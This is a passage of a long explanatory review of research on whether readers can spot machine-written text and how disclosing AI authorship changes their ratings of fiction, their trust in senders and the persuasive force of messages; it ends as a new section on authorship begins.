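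The gain was also modest. A score of 65% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, although that average includes the early pairs, before readers had learnt much. One model wrote every machine passage, and it was set to always choose the most likely next word, which tends to make text repetitive. In one passage, a mushroom expert lists what he loves about mushrooms in sentence after sentence beginning "I love". The experiment didn't test whether readers kept the skill or whether they could apply it to another model's text.

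Other attempts at training have done less well. Jakesch and colleagues told half the readers of freelancer profiles whether each answer was right, but accuracy stayed at 51%. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested people on advice about diabetes and back pain. Neither basic training in recognising AI text nor living with the condition helped. The freelancer profiles probably offered too little to learn from, since even the rule based on nonsense and repetition reached only 59%. Clark's readers, who gained about five points from three explained examples, may have had too little practice.

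### Whether the skill lasts as models change

Lists of words typical of AI writing go out of date quickly, so a reader who learnt one in 2024 would now need a different one. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "showcase" surged in 2024 and had fallen back by 2026. Authors may have started to avoid words associated with AI, or newer models may have stopped producing them. The study finds the second explanation plausible, because other signs of AI assistance, such as a wider vocabulary, did not fall back. In astronomy papers, "delve" has declined since mid-2024 while "underscore" has kept rising, according to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026).

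Broader habits of style change too. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2024 wrote more formally and relied more on nouns, while those from 2026 are more direct and argumentative. Readers who still expect machine prose to be stiff will miss much of it. *StoryScope* (2026), which compares human and machine fiction, notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models did. It also found that models' storytelling choices still distinguish them from human authors after the surface style is removed. Those differences were found by computational analysis of tens of thousands of stories, so readers may not be able to see them in a single story.

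Results from Russell's five readers suggest which clues still work on a new model. The reader who relied most on vocabulary had never used Anthropic's Claude, and missed 20% of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet while wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones. The reader who concentrated on flow and detail caught 100% of o1-Pro's articles, and the one who concentrated on quotations caught 93%. This fits the idea that clues about content last longer than clues about words, but two readers are not much evidence, and o1-Pro dates from 2024.

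In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), professional writers learnt that the passage they had preferred came from a model trained further on high-quality books. Many then said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They said this just after an unwelcome surprise, so it is better evidence that they had lost confidence than that they had become worse at telling the two apart.

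### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside experiments, nobody asks readers to look for machine-written text, and they seldom find out whether they were right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined what readers say unprompted in 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model scored each review for suspicion that AI had written the book, and flagged 38 of them (4.4%). On closer reading, two of the 38 made no such accusation. Suspicion was most common for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews raised it. In every other category the share was below 6%.

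The remaining 36 reviewers differed in the evidence they gave. Eight pointed mainly to prose style, seven to shallow content and four to poor writing, while seven gave no evidence. Others relied on cues that don't require judging the prose. Three doubted that the author existed, and four pointed to visible AI output, such as odd pictures in a colouring book. Several reviewers independently accused the same few books. Such agreement deserves more weight than a single complaint, though reviewers can also repeat one another or share a prejudice.

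Some of the accusations were certainly false. Two reviewers said that AI had written books published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. Others seem to have used "AI" as a general term for bad writing. One reviewer of a computer-security guide couldn't decide between "AI slop", poor editing and an author whose first language wasn't English. Like the profile readers, some took clumsy grammar as a sign of a machine, where Russell's experienced readers took it as a sign of a person. (The Amazon study points out that some of these books may come from older or cheaper models, whose grammar is worse.)

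Reviewers were also more likely to suspect AI when the book was about AI. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13% of those for books about AI also raised that suspicion, compared with 4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help. Readers of AI books may think of AI more readily, or more of those books may really be machine-written. Nobody knows who wrote the books, so the study can't separate these explanations or show how often the reviewers were right. It also used the critical reviews that other customers had voted most helpful, so the 4.4% doesn't describe readers in general.

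### Why most readers still score near chance

The near-chance and near-perfect results come from different readers doing different tasks. Russell's five readers had several hundred words of each article, and the ACL annotators usually had a human text beside the machine's. Most ordinary readers in the experiments had a short passage and nothing to compare it with. The successful readers also read only eight to 12 articles an hour, while Jakesch's typical reader spent 14 seconds on a profile. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the profile readers who took longer were no more accurate.

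Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. In one of the studies Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, a *d′* of about 0.5. Frequent use of AI also seems insufficient. The Czech experiment found no link between accuracy and how often people used language models, and one of Russell's four unsuccessful readers used them every day, but not for writing. Four of the five successful readers were editors, proofreaders or freelance writers, and the fifth taught languages. People who work on machine prose line by line have more opportunity to learn its patterns than people who ask a chatbot for information.

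That explanation is plausible but untested. Russell's study did not randomly assign people to practise editing machine-written text, so its results cannot separate practice from talent. The Czech experiment did assign feedback at random, but the gain was about ten percentage points, far less than the gap between Russell's two groups. Longer training might close more of that gap. For now, anyone who needs reliable readers has to test them on texts of known origin and retest them when the models change, because neither confidence nor frequent use of AI identifies them.

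## How ratings of fiction and poetry change when a machine is named as author

Most readers can't reliably tell that a machine wrote a text, so they usually find out by being told. Readers in Porter and Machery's study rated poems lower when they were told AI had written them. Other researchers have since reported the same drop for fiction and have looked hard for conditions that eliminate it.

### Sixteen experiments, mostly on ChatGPT's writing

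*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 online experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers preregistered the experiments, which means they put their plans on record before collecting data. ChatGPT wrote the texts for every experiment except the last.

Each person read a short text and rated it. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that an AI had written the text, and told the others that a person had. They described that person as "a poet" in the first experiment and usually as "a participant in a prior study" after that. In the early experiments, readers rated quality, creativity and enjoyment from 1 to 7. Later experiments mostly used a measure of the text's overall appeal.

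Naming AI as the author lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A text that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. This drop is small compared with ordinary differences in taste. In the first experiment, 1,342 people read ChatGPT's poems about impermanence, regret or memory. The label changed ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

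The drop in ratings wasn't clear every time. When the researchers used a mixture of poems and prose with different emotional tones, only enjoyment fell significantly. But over 15 months, ratings fell too consistently for chance to explain.

As in Porter and Machery's comparison, no group read the texts unlabelled, so the 6.2% gap could include a bonus for the human label. The bonus is probably modest, since an anonymous survey participant has little literary prestige. The gap might be wider if the human label named a famous author.

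### Attempts to make the penalty go away

Having found the penalty, Raj and colleagues spent most of the series trying to shrink it.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, and the emotional tone | No significant change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens once, but not when repeated |
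| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No change |
| Having readers start with an article on AI's abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger once, but not in three later experiments |
| Saying that a person wrote the text using AI | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

The result closest to a success came from stories about aliens, but it did not replicate. Readers might plausibly care less whether an author is human when the characters aren't, and in one experiment the AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less for these stories. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new stories, the effect disappeared, and the difference in creativity ratings was slightly in the opposite direction. The finding that a humanised AI annoyed readers more also failed to replicate. Testing this many combinations will produce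 a few significant results by chance, so the repeat experiments deserve more weight than the originals.

In one experiment, the gap in ratings between "human" and "AI" authors narrowed when both descriptions presented AI as a tool, because readers marked down the human who had used it. Raj and colleagues then tested this directly by telling 665 people that a text was by a person, by an AI, or by a person using an AI model. Readers rated the last two about equally poorly.

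So readers were no more lenient toward mixed authorship. But "using an AI model" could cover anything from a spelling check to a complete draft, and readers may have assumed heavy use. A more exact statement of what the person did might lower ratings less, but these experiments didn't test that.

In the last and most informative experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's texts with five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, and gave 1,572 people the same three descriptions. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when the stated author was an AI and by 0.390 when it was a person using AI. Since the labels lowered ratings even for prize-winning human stories, they must do more than alert readers to real weaknesses in ChatGPT's prose that they would otherwise have missed. Better writing by models therefore won't necessarily remove the penalty.

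### Whether authenticity explains it

Raj and colleagues think that readers rate text labeled as AI-written lower because it seems less authentic. They measured perceived authenticity in eight of the experiments. The AI label lowered it each time, and readers who found a text less authentic also rated it lower. After adjusting for authenticity, the researchers generally found no significant effect of the label itself. In two experiments they also measured whether readers felt that AI threatened human identity, but this did not explain the lower ratings.

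The evidence that perceived authenticity explains the penalty is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but readers rated authenticity in the same sitting as the text, and a reader who dislikes a story may well rate it lower on everything. In some experiments, other impressions accounted for the penalty statistically in the same way, including how much effort the text seemed to have taken and whether its author seemed capable of emotion. The explanation may also be partly circular. If "authentic" partly means "written by a person", then readers who call an AI-labelled story inauthentic are partly repeating what the researchers told them.

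The label may also act earlier, while people are reading. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes research in which people read identical metaphors credited either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. They found the poet's metaphors more meaningful, processed them faster and produced richer interpretations. If that happens with stories, a reader who gives the AI-labelled version a lower score may be reporting a worse experience accurately. (Fame is mixed up with humanity in this comparison, so some of the effect may belong to the poet's reputation.)

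### Preferring the machine's story and marking it down

Raj and colleagues changed the label but rarely the real author, so their results don't show how machine stories compare with human ones. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both in *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. They used six short stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Each of 1,682 people (1,498 in the preprint) read one story. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

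Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). But readers also rated a story higher on both measures when they believed a person had written it. ChatGPT's stories received the highest ratings when they were labelled as human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

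These findings are consistent because the text and the label each affect the rating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers like ChatGPT's story 0.3 points better than the human one, and that an AI label lowers any story's rating by 0.4 points. Together, these effects would produce the same pattern.

| Invented ratings | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written story | 5.0 | 4.6 |
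| ChatGPT's story | 5.3 | 4.9 |

ChatGPT's story is rated 0.3 points higher than the human story in either column. With truthful labels, however, the human story is ahead, 5.0 to 4.9. If the AI label lowered ratings by only 0.2 points, ChatGPT's story would be ahead even when honestly labelled, 5.1 to 5.0. Which story readers favour under honest labelling therefore depends on whether the label lowers ratings by more than ChatGPT's 0.3-point lead.

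Readers could not have applied the discount without being told who wrote the stories. When Sears and Weisberg gave another 905 people one story by a human and one by an AI and asked who had written each, the readers did no better than chance. The Star reports that only about four in ten identified the AI stories. People who considered themselves experts in AI did better, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, a report for self-publishing authors, reasonably concludes that the differences are perceptible but that people immersed in literature generally don't find them.

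Weisberg suggests that readers liked ChatGPT's stories because they were clearer and easier to process. ChatGPT's stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them. Porter and Machery give a similar explanation for the popularity of ChatGPT's poems.

Of Sears and Weisberg's two main results, the effect of the label is more secure than the preference for ChatGPT's writing. They measured the label's effect by comparing ratings of the same stories under different labels, so it matters little that there were only six. The preference comes from comparing three ChatGPT stories with three human ones, so one unusually dull human story could produce much of it, however many people read the stories.

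Experiments with other stories had different results. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave each of 380 readers one of 200 stories written from 100 prompts, half of the stories by students and half by ChatGPT. Readers found the two kinds equally entertaining but were less absorbed by ChatGPT's. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) summarises work by Haoran Chu and a colleague in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as the human ones. Labelling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

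In an informal test in 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. Readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and again preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence (2025) declined to say which author had written the story in second place, to avoid embarrassing the others. One commenter claimed to have identified all but one of the stories by assuming that a human story would have a point.

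The skill of the human writers doesn't explain this pattern, since ChatGPT did worse against students than against professionals. Newer models and the choice of stories may each explain some of it. Appel's 200 stories are a much broader sample than Lawrence's eight or Villanova's six. Whether readers prefer machine fiction therefore seems to depend on the model and the stories, while most of the experiments that tested the machine-author label found that it lowered ratings.

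### Whether readers back the preference with money

People lose nothing by giving a story a lower score, so Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked whether they would also give up something they valued. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and recruited a nationally representative sample of 654 people. Some saw the story labeled as human-written and others saw it labeled as AI-written. Participants rated the story and reported how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The researchers also recorded how long participants spent on the story.

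The AI label lowered participants' assessments, as usual. But it made no significant difference to how long they read, how much money they would pay or how much work they would do, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

People may state this preference only because it sounds right, but the experiment could easily have missed a real but small effect on spending. With about 327 people under each label, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, which is larger than the label's effect on ratings in Raj's first experiment.

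The other reason is that people were offered the ending of a story they had already started, which they couldn't get from any other story. A reader who is slightly put off by AI might pay full price for that ending but, in a bookshop, choose a book by a person instead.

Raj and colleagues ran a small, similar test in one of their experiments with a humanised AI, where 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The label didn't affect how many did so. But the plain AI label didn't significantly lower appeal ratings in that experiment either, so we can learn little from it about people who dislike a text and pay anyway.

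Sales figures record real purchases, but they don't measure the effect of naming a machine as author. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and matched them to Amazon sales. Books in which the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of the sales around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and 71.7% of the sales, so on average they sold nearly twice as many copies per title as the first group.

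None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so a disclosure penalty can't explain the lower sales of the AI-heavy books unless buyers guessed. Those books may have been worse, or their writers may have had fewer loyal readers and spent less on covers and advertising. Books with a smaller amount of AI text made up 17.1% of the titles and nearly the same share of sales, 16.2%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who checked 1,000-word previews for AI and found that the flagged books got lower ratings and sold less. At least for these whole books, readers evidently didn't share the Villanova participants' taste for machine fiction.

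Some of the books that didn't disclose their use of AI sold very well. The most successful one with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. Nobody knows how many of those buyers would still have bought it if the cover had disclosed the AI text.

In 2026 Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. This is the clearest costly reaction to disclosure so far, but it doesn't show what readers would have done, because a publisher also has to consider its reputation and its other authors. To test readers' reactions, someone would have to offer them two comparable books at the same price, one openly machine-written, and see which they bought with their own money.

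### Whether the penalty is fading

Experiments so far give little sign that people mind AI writing less as it becomes ordinary, though they may in time. Raj and colleagues found the penalty throughout their 15 months, with the weakest results early on. They suggest that the novelty of ChatGPT may have softened readers' reactions in March 2023, in which case the penalty would have grown at first. The Villanova paper also reports the penalty in an experiment published in August 2026, though the data are older.

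Michigan Ross reports that Raj, Berg and Seamans consider it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse. Comparing the size of the effect across these papers wouldn't answer it, because they used different stories, scales and descriptions of the human author. Researchers would need to ask new readers the same questions about the same texts every year.

Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference in the penalty between people who were familiar with AI tools and people who weren't, which is some evidence against the idea that using AI by itself removes the prejudice. Social norms can still change in ways that a comparison between individuals doesn't pick up. For example, if everyone comes to assume that writers use AI, readers may no longer be surprised when a writer admits to it.

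Reading more machine-written fiction won't necessarily have that effect, because so much of it is unlabelled. By mid-2026, books with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of the sales that Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked, up from almost none in early 2023. A reader can enjoy dozens of such novels and have no reason to reconsider her opinion of machine authors.

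## How disclosure changes trust in the sender and the force of a message

The sender of an apology, a cover letter or a political message wants something from the reader, such as forgiveness, a job or support for a policy. The reader has to decide whether to trust the sender and whether to go along with the message, as well as whether it is well written. Learning that a machine wrote it can change one of these judgements without changing the others, which is probably why experiments on disclosure seem to contradict one another.

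### Readers who know nothing about the source

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, it was a thank-you letter from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, each a little over 200 words long.

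After reading the email, some people learnt that Alex had written every word. Others learnt that Alex had generated the whole text with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third group had to imagine being unsure which of these was true. The rest got no information about the source, and the researchers didn't mention AI to them until they had judged Alex. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers standardised and averaged these ratings, so a score of zero is the average for the whole experiment.

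| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers' judgments of Alex differed by 1.69 standard deviations depending on whether they thought Alex or a chatbot wrote the email. That is roughly ten times the effect Raj and colleagues found for poems, although their readers were judging the poem rather than a person.

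The readers who knew nothing about how the email was written matter most, because nearly everyone who opens an email is in their position. They also provide the baseline that many of the fiction experiments lacked. Their impression of Alex was almost the same as that of readers who knew Alex had written the email. The human label therefore did not detectably improve readers' impression of Alex, and nearly all of the gap was a penalty for using AI.

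Zhu and Molnar used the unsure group to estimate how suspicious people are once they think about AI. If an unsure reader's impression is an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each author seems, then the implied probability that a chatbot wrote the email is:

*p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gives a probability of about zero for readers who knew nothing, which suggests that they didn't consider AI at all. Karle Flanagan seems to have read the first student's apology the same way.

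Zhu and Molnar call even the unsure readers' impressions too positive, since 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That is a share of people, but a recipient needs to know what share of messages a chatbot wrote. Participants had used chatbots for messages on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), sometimes only for editing. An estimated 19% chance that a chatbot wrote an entire email doesn't look naive by comparison. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that the estimate may also be too low, because people who suspect AI may still give the sender the benefit of the doubt to avoid a false accusation.

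In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later had the same result with 654 new people and different messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. This time readers also estimated how much time and thought the sender had put in and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Readers who knew that AI had written the message gave lower estimates on all three. The lower estimates of thought and accuracy accounted statistically for the whole penalty, though people who already dislike a sender may also assume that the sender made little effort.

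Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, but penalised it slightly less when they knew about it.

The penalty in the first experiment was probably larger than it would be for someone who admits to using AI, for two reasons. Alex left the whole email to the chatbot, while many people use one to improve their own draft. Also, the researchers, not Alex, revealed the chatbot's role after people had read the email, so readers may have judged Alex more harshly partly for keeping quiet.

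### Admitting it and being found out

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments on more than 5,000 people, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that trust fell whenever someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Several of these cases have little to do with writing, so the loss of trust seems to apply to handing work to a machine more generally.

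Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when the sender disclosed it. Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that disclosure may be the better policy (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, University of Arizona, 2025). For a particular sender, that depends on the risk of being caught, which may be low if recipients are as unsuspecting as those Zhu and Molnar studied.

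Disclosure still lowered trust when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked its output. Zhu and Molnar cite Glikson and Asscher's study of apologies, in which people reacted less negatively when AI had given only limited help, such as translation or grammar correction. The two findings are compatible if limited help lowers trust, but by less than extensive help does.

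Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people expect human effort in certain kinds of work and regard AI use there as less legitimate. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tested a more detailed version of this idea. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and then less authentic, and trust fell as a result. Zhu and Molnar's results also involve effort and sincerity, so the two teams broadly agree about what readers think is missing.

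If so, disclosure should do the most harm where a message is supposed to show effort and sincerity. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested this with 261 people in Japan and 18 texts, which ranged from an encyclopedia entry to a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, and rated the author again. The stated percentage varied at random between 0 and 100, although GPT-4o had written all the texts.

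Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell after readers learned about the AI, especially for social and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Because everyone formed an impression before hearing about the AI, this experiment also resembles an author being found out more than one admitting AI use at the outset. Some people may have changed their ratings simply because the researchers asked the same questions twice.

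### Policy arguments that kept their force

A label made much less difference in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies that most Americans don't hold strong views about, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 people rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument for it. Some saw a label that credited the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one that credited it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

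The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. About nine in ten readers believed the labels, so they hadn't ignored them.

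The experiment can't rule out a modest loss of persuasive force. The confidence interval for the comparison with unlabelled messages extends to a loss of 1.73 points, nearly a fifth of the average effect. Compared with messages labelled as human-written, the loss could be as much as 2.89 points. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older readers responded about three points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

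Some of the design choices may have reduced the label's effect on how persuasive the arguments were. The label called the AI an "expert", which made it sound authoritative, and a label required by law would probably leave that word out. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsements. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers find such arguments credible whoever wrote them, and that a label might weaken a message built on personal stories more.

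Unlike Alex's thank-you letter, the message in this experiment came from a sender nobody had a relationship with, and it didn't require readers to trust any particular person. The kind of disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news articles give about their use of AI, found that not every disclosure reduces trust.

### LinkedIn posts and research summaries

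Most AI-assisted writing has no label, so its effect on readers depends on the text and on what they suspect. In a study by Joos and colleagues, readers rated LinkedIn posts before hearing anything about AI. Posts rewritten with a model scored almost the same for trustworthiness as the originals, averaging 0.02 points higher on a five-point scale. The confidence interval rules out a difference of much more than a tenth of a point in either direction.

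The average combines results that differed somewhat between prompts. One prompt asked the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated these posts 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.24 points higher for transparency than posts the model had only refined. The transparency questions included whether it was clear what the information was based on, although some of the information in these posts wasn't based on anything the author had supplied.

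Suspicion can lower trust even without a label. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers who believed that AI had written some of the profiles trusted the suspicious-looking ones less, but readers who believed that AI had written all of them did not. People may therefore penalise AI use mainly when it makes one writer look worse than another, and they can penalise someone who didn't use AI.

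Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, studied both the text and readers' beliefs about it. They recruited 69 people with training in machine learning to judge the abstracts of research papers. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by a model, and a version the model generated from the full paper. Half the readers saw who had written each abstract and half had to guess.

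Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest. This doesn't conflict with the penalty that Raj and colleagues found for a person using AI. That penalty came from the description alone, whereas these abstracts themselves differed. The low score for fully generated abstracts may be out of date, because they were written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

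Readers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident that they could. Their beliefs about who wrote an abstract were still related to how clear, comprehensive, engaging and credible they found it, and they preferred abstracts they thought a human had written. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that beliefs shaped the ratings, but readers who had to guess may also have attributed an abstract to a human because they liked it.

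### How AI help changes the impression of a writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied undisclosed help on a much larger scale and found that it changes what readers think of the writer as well as the text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about their opinions on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full text. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

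Readers rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when they had used AI, and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Writers who had used AI also came across as more optimistic and less angry, and readers were far more likely to place them in higher education and income categories and to take them for native English speakers. Impressions shifted in much the same direction with all three models. The shifts were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

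Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against the impression given by the writer's own paragraph, which may itself be misleading. A person with firm, well-informed views can write a hesitant paragraph, and AI help might then give readers a more accurate impression of that person. In just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. The inferences about income or native language are harder to defend this way, because AI help doesn't change either.

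Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. In a follow-up study, explicitly warning writers about these effects did not reliably change either figure. This is discouraging for human review, because the writers knew a model had produced the text and were the best available judges of their own opinions. They had little at stake, though, and might check a letter to an employer more carefully.

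The researchers also tried to fix the problem in the model's output. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. Generating several paragraphs and automatically choosing the one predicted to stay closest to that position cut the added extremeness by about half. But writers preferred the AI version only 49% of the time with this fix, compared with 59% without it, probably because the chosen paragraphs also made the writers seem less clear and confident.

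Two further experiments tested whether AI help changes what readers do and believe. In one, 802 readers could each send part of a real 20 pence to a paragraph's author. They were told that the author would receive triple what they sent and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In the other experiment, which had 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions on a 100-point scale by 1.41 points more than unassisted ones did.

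The advantages in trust and persuasion were both larger for paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortions themselves produce the extra trust and persuasion. A simpler possibility is that readers in those comparisons were responding to the difference between good and bad writing, since AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak.

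The quality of the original writing may also explain why AI help increased trust here but not on LinkedIn. Joos and colleagues used published posts that people had written for a professional audience, so a model had less to improve than it would in a paragraph by a paid survey participant. The two studies also measured trust differently, one with a rating and the other with money.

### Trusting the sender, rating the text and being moved by it

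Disclosure can lower readers' opinion of the sender without lowering their opinion of the message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people who learnt that AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but rated the advice no lower and were just as willing to use or share it. Akpinar and colleagues cite a similar result by Rae: readers thought that creators who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but didn't trust the quality of the text any less.

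One likely reason is that when readers find out a chatbot wrote a message, they learn more about the sender's effort than about the strength of an argument. A thank-you letter is supposed to show that the friend who sent it cared, but a friend who used a chatbot may have spent only a few seconds on it. If a chatbot wrote the case for paying student athletes, the reader can still judge the facts and reasoning. A cover letter falls in between, because it makes claims about the applicant and is also a sample of the applicant's work.

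An AI label can still make a good argument less persuasive. The same survey describes an experiment in which arguments labelled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, especially when the label described the human as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues described both the human and the AI as experts, which may be why they found no clear difference. In fiction, where there is usually no argument to assess, an AI label lowers ratings of the text itself.

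Evidence about how disclosure affects one response, such as trust in the sender, doesn't show how it affects another, such as persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how far it changes their minds. A label may make readers think less of a campaign for using AI without making its leaflets less persuasive. An employer may admire a job applicant's letter and still trust the applicant less for admitting to using AI.

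## Whether marking down machine-written text is a mistake

Readers who think less of a text after learning that a machine wrote it may be making an error, or they may be responding sensibly to what they have learnt. People who call the drop a bias usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The text with an AI label and the text with a human label are word for word the same.
2. A text's worth to a reader depends only on its words.
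3. Readers rate the text lower when it has the AI label.
4. So the lower rating is an error.

Experimenters guarantee the first premise by changing only the label, and the third held in most of the experiments on fiction, so the dispute is about the second. *Creating a digital poet* (2026), a study in which readers trained in the humanities judged poems blind, comes close to making the whole argument. It concludes that the author's identity "biases the judgment", but adds that authorship is not irrelevant.

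### The case for judging only the words

Wimsatt and Beardsley defended something like the second premise about poetry in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They argued that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and if not, a critic who looks for the intention is no longer judging the poem. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where we ask only that it work.

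Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that one critic misread a John Donne poem because of what he knew about the poet. Donne wrote that "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. The critic knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy and took the phrase to mean the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley object that this motion is smooth and never stops, while Donne describes something violent that is already over, which fits an earthquake. An AI label could distract a reader from the words in the same way.

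Barthes (1977), in *The Death of the Author*, went further and wanted to remove the author from criticism altogether. He argued that language speaks, not the author, and that the quotations that make up a text come together only in the reader. This describes a language model quite well, though it is a strange way to describe a poet like Donne.

Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed that a person had written the poem, and denied only that its success should be judged by what that person intended. Their defence of the second premise extends easily to machine-written poems, since a poem, like a pudding, can be judged without knowing who made it. But it doesn't cover most of what people use language models to write, such as emails. Wimsatt and Beardsley said that "practical messages", unlike poems, succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention.

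### What authorship is evidence of

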